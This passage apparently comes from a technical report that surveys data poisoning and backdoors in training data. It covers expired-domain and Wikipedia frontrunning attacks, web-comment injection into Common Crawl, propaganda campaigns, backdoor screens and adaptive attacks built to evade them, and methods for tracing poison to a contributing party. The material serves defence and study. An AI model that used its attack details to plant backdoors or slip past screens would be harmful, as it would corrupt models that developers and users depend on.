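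Those data sets each had one dominant hidden instruction. A contributor's share would also have many legitimate features, and a recovered instruction might describe those instead of the hidden behaviour, although Hu, Koyejo and Potts had some success with mixtures of hidden-trait and unrelated data. Their main experiments don't include Phantom Transfer or a preference that depends on a trigger, where the recovered text would have to state the condition as well as the behaviour. The experiments also don't test how much of an attack would remain if the attacker ran the detector first and submitted only data that passed.

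## Measurements and incidents on the public web

The attackers in those experiments wrote or picked the training data themselves. A project that trains on web text also takes data from people outside the project. In the running example, each party supplies 65 million documents, far more than most companies have written, so many of these documents would come from the web. Anyone who can change a page before a crawler copies it can therefore contribute training data.

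A dishonest party can also plant poisoned data on somebody else's website and then submit the page as part of an ordinary crawl. The other parties may find the poisoned data but will struggle to prove who wrote it.

### Expired web addresses

Early poisoning research mostly assumed that the attacker could get its examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten public data sets, three of faces and seven of captioned images.

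Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of these data sets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, instead of the images. Users download the images themselves, and the images at those addresses can change after the list is published. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve any image at the listed addresses, though they can't alter the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer saw one image and later users get another.

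In 2022 they looked up the domains in all ten data sets and checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. These are their figures for five of the ten:

| Data set | Released | Images | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
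| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy expired domains that hosted 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. Carlini and Terzis had needed only 300 poisoned images for their backdoor, though they also chose the captions. Older data sets were generally easier to poison, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

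Buying a domain affects only people who download the data afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each data set, served an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a data set only if it requested at least 90% of that set's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to their domains were for those images. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

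They also tested whether poisoned images work when the attacker can't change the captions. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, all from domains that together cost no more than $1,000, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The poisoned images, 0.00025% of the data, made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts, and made a standard safety filter flag a chosen image as pornographic or otherwise unsafe in over 90%. As in the feature collision attack on fish and dogs, only the chosen image triggers the error.

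### Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker who can't buy a page may still be able to change it for a few minutes. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule, which was twice a month for the English edition at the time of the study. If a malicious edit is on the page when the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in that copy even after a volunteer removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

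The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach a given article. The program took nearly a day, worked through the articles in order of their identification numbers, and kept a similar pace each time. The predicted time for article $i$ is therefore

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the current run, which Wikipedia announces, and the other two terms are the times for the same article and the same start in the previous run. Wikipedia doesn't publish $t_{i,\mathrm{prev}}$, but the public edit history narrows it down, because each copy includes some edits and misses later ones.

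Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about as much. Roughly a third of the edits that volunteers eventually undid had lasted more than an hour. From these numbers, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves. They concede that rate limits and bans would stop anyone from reaching these shares, but a backdoor attacker doesn't need to poison that much of Wikipedia.

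### The fixes and their limits

Maintainers can counter split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so users can discard any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten data sets added hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

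Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the others had presumably changed size or format. Some newer data sets don't include hashes at all. The revised version of the paper lists three that appeared after its first release, including the image links in Falcon RefinedWeb.

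For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, a randomly timed edit misses the copy about 90% of the time. Another option is to delay releasing each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

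Four parties who train together can close the split-view gap more easily than the public can, because they can store the documents themselves and agree on hashes before training. The hashes would also prove that every party trained on the same copy. Hashes can't help if somebody poisoned a page before the first crawl. Carlini and colleagues offer no firm solution for general web archives, which have no trusted original to compare against.

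### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could get text into the Common Crawl portion by commenting on other people's websites.

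Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a planted text ends up in the training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured})$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored pages with short poisoned questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to pull the main text out of a page. The poison survived in 71.9% of cases. For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters in order. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality score kept 47.1% of what remained, which comes to 5.5%. The whole product is

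$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page in the crawl that takes comments.

A realistic attacker wants far fewer poisoned documents. In one case, 250 were enough for a gibberish backdoor. To get that many into the final set, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' survey let visitors post without an account. The estimate also assumes that the project trains on everything that passes the filters. If it used a random tenth, the attacker would need ten times as many comments.

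The 250 documents are a poor match for comments. Each contained well over a thousand tokens, including a long stretch of gibberish, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50 tokens and appears in a page of unrelated text. Nobody has tested whether 250 such comments can plant a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites because this might have harmed people. Their simulation shows fairly reliably what one published set of programs does with a poisoned page, and it can be repeated whenever the programs change. It can't show how many comments a spam filter or moderator would have deleted, or whether the crawler would have returned after a comment appeared. It also treats every page alike, although an attacker could favour pages that resemble what the filters keep. The true figure could be well above or below 0.13%.

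### What survives the cleaning

Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements fail completely as a route into training data, even though an advertiser can pay to put its own words on thousands of websites. None of the more than one million advertising slots in stored pages contained a text advertisement, because a script fills each slot when a person opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages with a browser that does run them, most of the advertisements loaded inside sealed frames that the text extraction can't read.

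Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which destroys certain kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, random characters survived in 1.2% of them. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but the odd string meant to trigger them survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting may therefore protect well against backdoors triggered by a rare string, but it would probably do much less against those triggered by an ordinary topic or name.

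Knowing the filters gave the attacker little help. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had passed, but the comments did not become significantly more likely to pass. The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment passes depends mostly on the rest of the page. A party that submits complete documents does not face this limitation.

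### What the comments do to a model

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with poison mixed in. The poison had no trigger and praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the results with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, before and after instruction tuning on clean conversations.

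| Parameters | Clean, before tuning | Poisoned, before tuning | Clean, after tuning | Poisoned, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the bias was about equally strong in models of every size. Tuning removed more of it from the larger models, and the 2.7 points left in the largest could be due to chance, since the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies. When the poison looked like ordinary prose, without labels marking question and answer, no bias remained in the largest model after tuning.

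A dose of 0.001%, a hundredth of the previous one, still shifted the largest model by 11 points before post-training. This dose is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of typical length. At HalfLife's rates, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments to get that many through. Ordinary post-training nearly erases the resulting preference.

### Training and live search

Most reported cases of poisoned chatbots involve no training. Many chatbots search the web when asked a question and put the pages they find into the prompt. A false page can change the answer within hours, and the effect stops when the search tool drops the page. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, takes months to reach users, and its effect remains after the page is gone.

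Reports often confuse poisoned training data with false pages that an AI finds through live search. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier) quotes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini was repeating it. Gemini almost certainly found the ranking through live search, because no developer retrains a large model that fast. In June 2026, AI-generated results on the search engine DuckDuckGo wrongly stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to a Reddit group that invents news to mislead AI models, and partly to the AI mixing up its sources. Both incidents involved a clear intent to mislead and a clear effect, but neither is evidence of poisoned training data.

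### The Pravda network

The largest known campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, inferred that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI models, since the sites made little effort to reach human readers. There is more direct evidence of intent for a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, leaked plans describe imitation encyclopedias built to sway search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The agency launched at least three such sites before their hosting company blocked them.

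Some of Pravda's text has reached the archives that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on online influence, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 of the network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It is harder to say whether any model learned from them. DFRLab tested for this by giving a model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued the text word for word. It used the version of Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B that has had no post-training. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

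The same test did work on an older article. The Russian broadcaster RT published a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine in January 2023, Common Crawl stored it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost exactly. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl held from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl stored only empty pages for articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, because scripts load their text. It misses advertisements for the same reason.

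Llama continued the RT article when given its opening, but a model without post-training does this with any familiar text, so the result is evidence that Llama memorised the story and doesn't show that it would assert it. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models and warns that only a full retraining could remove the damage. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that warning is too strong, at least for simple preferences in small models.

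Studies disagree widely on how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Under 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher earlier figures to small, hand-picked sets of questions.

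At the opposite extreme, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers to questions on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. These results are compatible if the rate depends mostly on the choice of subject. When almost nobody else has written about a subject, a search returns mainly the propagandist's pages. Training data may have a similar weakness, since poison works best when clean data seldom contains the same signal.

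None of these studies separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza, wrote of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which describes search. Pravda is good evidence that a state-aligned operation can fill an archive with text, but very weak evidence of how that text affects a model's weights.

### Sabotage by artists and activists

Nightshade is a free program that makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. Artists openly use it against companies that train on their work without permission. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 250,000 downloads in Nightshade's first five days. It also cites experiments by Nightshade's designers in which fewer than 100 poisoned images corrupted what Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, produced for a chosen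 prompt. Later researchers found that such protections weaken when the developer adapts its training or simply enlarges the images first. The download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures reached a training set or whether they harmed a commercial model.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that started around the beginning of 2026, targets language models. Its anonymous organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and Futurism reports a claim that they work for large American AI companies. Their server generates a new piece of faulty text or code for every request. Website owners who support the campaign direct any AI crawler that visits their sites to this server.

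Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these documents and examined a sample by hand. Two thirds of the code files contained errors such as reversed logic or calls to functions that don't exist. The filters that prepared the training data for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, still kept 93.6% of the files, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose passed, depending on which of three filtering systems the researchers used. The filters rejected prose mostly because of its format, and they rejected genuine technical manuals for the same reason.

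Very little of Poison Fountain's output has turned up in public archives. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the campaign's own server in the first half of 2026. The count could have missed copies on supporters' websites, because every document is different, which leaves no known text to search for. Poison Fountain's output has no trigger and is meant to make models worse in general. That kind of damage depends on the share of corrupted data, so 14 documents among billions should have no effect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, and they cite no measured effect on anyone else's model.

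The researchers traced one junk page into a released training set. The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with random but grammatical-looking text. They found it among 443 million documents of FineWeb, a widely used open collection, and its time stamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. Common Crawl had stored 36 maze pages in the period they searched, so the filters had caught most of them. One harmless page can't affect a model, but its presence in real data confirms that text from a hostile website can pass every stage that Graf and colleagues simulated.

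### The missing backdoor

None of these incidents is a confirmed backdoor in a deployed model that was traced to its training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, but found no evidence of it. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M, where 175 million images had changed within months, and saw nothing malicious. Their search covered two data sets up to 2022 and one method of attack.

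The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that no deployed model has such a backdoor. The known campaigns were easy to notice because Pravda's articles are public and Poison Fountain advertises for volunteers. A backdoor with a rare trigger would produce no strange answers for users to report, and few outsiders could trace one to its source, because most commercial developers keep their training data secret. If five deployed models had backdoors, and each backdoor had an independent 5% chance of being exposed and traced, the chance of hearing about none of them would still be 0.95⁵, or 77%.

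The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence against crude, large-scale ones, which somebody would probably have noticed. It also fits the simpler explanation that few people have tried. Until late 2025, most attackers would have assumed that they needed to control a fixed percentage of an enormous training set, and there has been little time for backdoors to be discovered in models trained since then. If the parties to a joint project stored the training data, they could at least search it for an attack that became known later. Nobody outside the company can do this for most commercial models.

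## Tests of audits that screen and trace contributed data

If the four parties store all their training data and let an auditor examine it, the simplest audit is to read documents at random. If 250 of one party's 65 million documents are poisoned, the auditor must read about 780,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At one document a minute, that is 13,000 hours, or between six and seven years of full-time work for one person, which a coalition of governments could easily fund. But this assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned document they read. An auditor who notices only one in ten must read about 7.8 million documents for the same chance of finding one.

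If the poisoned documents resemble each other, finding one makes it much easier to find the rest. For example, if they all contain the same odd string, a text search for it will find the other 249 in a set of 250. That search would not work on faintly slanted answers like those in Phantom Transfer, because they contain no such string.

An automatic filter can check every document, but it will also flag clean ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 650,000 clean documents in each party's share. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, they make up only one in 2,600 of those flagged. Counting flags doesn't identify the guilty party either, because the count in an honest party's share would vary by about 800 by chance alone.

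If the project deletes whatever the filter flags, false alarms matter less and the catch rate matters most. Losing a random 1% of the data would hardly affect the model, although the loss could hurt if the flags were concentrated in a rare language or a technical subject. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that removed 90% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. An attacker who expects such a filter can submit 2,500 documents, which is still only 0.004% of its share.

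### Letting the network expose the poison

The best-known screens are designed for image classifiers. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) starts from the fact that a dirty-label attack forces the network to react strongly to the trigger. If a photograph of a plane has the label "bird" and a trigger pixel, the pixel is the only part of the image that accounts for the label. After training, the network's internal representations of the poisoned images therefore share a feature that its representations of real birds lack.

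The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the list of numbers $R(x_i)$ that a late layer produces for each training image $x_i$. For each label, it subtracts the average list $\hat R$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each image gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as it expects to be poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest.

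Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 clean images per class. Usually ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the deletion. In the worst of their main results, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The procedure failed on raw pixels because the signal was too weak before training amplified it.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" also proves that its method separates nearly all the poison if the average poisoned and clean representations are at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. The required gap grows as poison becomes rarer, from about 11 standard deviations at 5% to about 1,250 for 250 documents in 65 million. Smaller gaps may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. The defender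 also needs labels to sort the data by, and ordinary pre-training text has none.

Correct labels also weaken the signal. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the screen on an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training images. The experimenters ran the screen on the class they knew was poisoned and had it flag 135 of that class's 800 images. It flagged none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one.

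### Two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also look inside a network trained on the suspect data. They record the last hidden layer's response to each training example, compress it to a few numbers, and split the examples with each label into two clusters. A network labels a real speed-limit sign by what is on it, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because of the trigger, so the two should end up in different clusters.

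The algorithm always produces two clusters, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- Train a new model without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed examples. It should agree with the labels of honest examples and assign poisoned ones to the class they really came from.
- Compare the sizes. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a small cluster.
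- Measure how well two clusters fit the data. A poor fit suggests that the class is clean.

The clustering separated poisoned from honest examples more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. An auditor can then average the images in a cluster and inspect the result. In one case, the average image clearly showed a stop sign with a sticky note on it.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried the third test on triggers that already existed in models nobody had attacked. Image sets containing these triggers scored no higher than clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

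### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures fail when clean images vary more among themselves, for example in background, than poisoned images differ from the rest, because the direction $v$ then follows the backgrounds. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by first estimating how clean data varies, using statistical methods that a small share of bad examples can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean data varies equally in every direction, which reveals differences in directions in which it originally varied little. Its outlier score combines an example's distance from the centre with its distance along the most suspicious directions.

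The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each screen and retraining. For the last row, the attacker split the poison into three groups, each with a different trigger pixel, then used all three pixels together on the finished model.

| Trigger and poison count | No screen | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
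| One pixel, 250 images | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 images | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Three pixels, 250 images | 91% | 37% | 91% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older screens made matters worse because they deleted clean images and left the poison in place. In a test of the label-consistent attack, SPECTRE also removed all 125 poisoned images, while spectral signatures removed one and clustering removed 17. Spectral signatures failed with 250 poisoned images here but worked in most of Tran and colleagues' own tests with that number, so the choice of trigger and class evidently matters a lot.

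SPECTRE needs direct access to the training data, which Hayase and colleagues say privacy rules can hinder. It also needs many clean examples in each class to estimate how they vary.

### Poison designed to pass

The attacker in these tests did not try to evade the screen. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much that assumption exaggerates a defence's effectiveness. They used five standard anomaly detectors, which removed training examples that were far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by the model, or unusual in similar ways. All the existing attacks they tried failed against these detectors.

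Their own attacks place poisoned examples close together, so a detector that looks for isolated examples misses them. For detectors that measure distance from a class average, the attacker adds the allowed distance as a constraint in an optimisation problem and searches for the most damaging examples within it. One version first picks bad weights that still fit the training data well, then solves for examples that will lead the learner to those weights, so the poisoned examples don't stand out as badly fitted. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

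The models were linear, and the attacker aimed to make them worse in general, not to plant a backdoor. The attacker also knew the honest training data, which a contributor would have to imitate. But a contributor can coordinate more easily than a stranger on the web, because it can plan its whole submission at once.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents backdoor attacks designed to defeat screens that inspect a network's representations. The attacker puts a trigger on images from every class, gives some of them the attacker's label, and leaves the correct labels on the others. The network can no longer fit the data by relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, and the representations of poisoned images blend in with those of clean ones. Because this weakens the link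 between the trigger and the attacker's label, the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in training and a full one afterwards.

The figures below are the percentages of 150 wrongly labelled images that each screen removed, averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10. SCAn is another screen that looks for two groups within a class.

| Screen | Ordinary patch | Label-consistent attack | Adaptive, blended trigger | Adaptive, patches |
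|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the adaptive attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. They needed only control of some training data. However, the 150 images carry visibly wrong labels, so an auditor who checked images against labels could catch what the screens missed. The attacks also became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of wrongly labelled images to 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. An auditor could combine the screens with a label check, but these experiments don't test whether an attacker could evade both at once.

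### What counts as a backdoor

All these screens rely on some assumption about poison, such as that it forms a separate group. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no screen can do without such assumptions. To support this, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone, so each image was still a plausible photograph of a cat with the right label. Models trained on the result tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added.

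The attacker may not have to change the data. In unaltered ImageNet, a tennis ball works as a trigger, since adding one to another picture can make a model label the picture "tennis ball". A screen that flagged every pattern that could be used this way would flag a great deal of legitimate data.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore propose a definite assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average confidence in the given label on examples with the feature, when $k$ other training examples also have it. The feature's strength is

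$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

or how much one more such example helps. A working backdoor must have a large $s(k)$ at some point, because the model ignores the trigger without poison and obeys it with enough. They assume that no other feature with the same number of examples is as strong.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they train many models on random halves of the data and estimate how much each training example raises the model's confidence on every other example. Poisoned examples raise confidence on one another, so the task is to find the group in which this effect is strongest. They prove that, under their assumption, this group is exactly the set of poisoned examples, provided the difference in strength between the trigger and other features is large enough compared with the error in the estimates. An exact search would take too long, so they run many quick, approximate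 searches and delete the examples that appear most often in the results.

In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the undefended models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the deletion, every model classified between 83% and 85% correctly, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model with clean ones, did as well in six tests and worse in the other two, both of which used correct labels. SPECTRE hardly helped against a simple attack with 1.5% poison, although it was nearly perfect in tests by Hayase and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. This is another reason not to expect a screen's published catch rate to hold for a new network or attack.

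The method failed at first on one attack that used a lot of poison. Half of the poison was enough for a complete backdoor, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples instead fixed the problem. A contributor could deliberately cause the same failure by submitting far more poison than the backdoor needs, and a defender who doesn't know how much was submitted would have to try several sample sizes.

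Khaddaj and colleagues address the objection that an attacker could plant a weaker trigger. They reply that some natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. That is a fair answer to the question of what a backdoor is, but it does little to reassure the other parties. The attacker wants a trigger that works and that only it knows about, even if a natural feature such as a tennis ball would work better.

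Their experiments used 100,000 trained models per setting, which rules the method out for large language models. The assumption also looks doubtful for web text. A set of 65 million documents must contain thousands of phrases, licence notices and product names that appear a few hundred times and that a model learns readily. An auditor who could list the strongest features would still have to decide which ones somebody intended as backdoors.

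### Screening text

Researchers have also applied the same tools to text and code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to code models. Every attack it tried succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

Draganov and colleagues reported that spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE failed against Phantom Transfer. However, they took the representations from a ready-made sentence model that had not been trained on the poisoned data. The original methods use a network trained on the suspect data, because training amplifies the trigger, so the result is weak evidence of how well those methods would work. A project with a public training algorithm could run the original methods by first training a small model on all the contributed data.

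Review by a language model does not need this amplification. In the ordinary version of Draganov and colleagues' review, the model reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes, then searches the whole data set and removes whatever matches. This works well on poison with a recognisable theme. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as having it read the token. A reviewer the same size as the model being trained would therefore add about a third to the project's computation, and one a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

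False alarms are a bigger problem than computation. At the rates Draganov and colleagues measured, their two ordinary filters would flag 2.3 million and 5.1 million honest documents in one party's share. A project could delete that many documents, but its staff could not read them all to find out who was cheating.

### Tracing a failure to a party

Once someone has seen the finished model misbehave, an auditor can look for the training examples that caused the misbehaviour without having to guess the poison's purpose. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan and colleagues sort the training examples into clusters and make the model approximately unlearn one cluster at a time. If the misbehaviour remains, they rule out that cluster as a cause, and they continue until they can rule out no more examples.

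In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) sought to identify the responsible party when no party may see another's data. The parties split their data into encrypted shares, and several servers jointly train the model on data that no server can read. Shan and colleagues' method is poorly suited to this setting because every round would have to process the whole data set to avoid revealing which examples were still suspect. Camel, an earlier system for encrypted training, unlearns each party's entire contribution in turn and checks whether the error disappears. This fails if two parties submitted the same poison, because removing only one party's data leaves the backdoor in place.

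UTrace compares gradients instead. Let $\hat z$ be the input that the model got wrong, together with the wrong answer. For each training example $z$, UTrace computes

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\cos\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\ \nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\big)$$

where $\theta_t$ are weights saved at several points in training, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at the time, and $\ell$ is the model's error. The cosine is high if learning from $z$ pushed the weights towards the mistake. A party's score is the average of its few highest values, usually the top 32, so a party can't hide a little poison behind a lot of honest data. An identical copy in another party's data doesn't change an example's score, which solves Camel's problem. The system stores compressed gradients during training, so the parties don't have to supply their data again.

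Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on images, film reviews and malware, with ten parties, one to four of them malicious. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors would lead to a false accusation about 0.1% of the time. The table shows the share of malicious parties that each method accused on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
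|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger patch, wrong labels | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| *Witches' Brew* | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| *Sleeper Agent* | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

With the trigger patch, unlearning also wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of honest parties. Some new attacks defeated unlearning almost completely. When the attacker added random wrong labels to the poisoned images, unlearning identified a lone culprit 22% of the time, compared with 99.5% for UTrace. For a backdoor in film reviews triggered by writing style, the rates were 5% for unlearning and 81% for UTrace.

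Correctly labelled poison was much harder to trace. This is a little surprising for *Witches' Brew*, because the attack aligns the poison's gradients with the attacker's goal, and UTrace measures that alignment. But the attack aligns the sum of the gradients, so perhaps no single image has to align closely. UTrace still always ranked a lone *Witches' Brew* attacker first, although half of those scores fell below the threshold. Investigators could therefore use the ranking to decide where to look, even when the score is too low to support an accusation.

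The ten parties had almost the same mix of data, which four real firms would not. If only one firm held medical records, UTrace would tend to trace a mistake about medicine to that firm whether or not it had cheated. UTrace also assumes that most parties are honest and that whoever reports the mistake isn't trying to frame somebody. A party that unknowingly copied a poisoned web page would get the blame for it.

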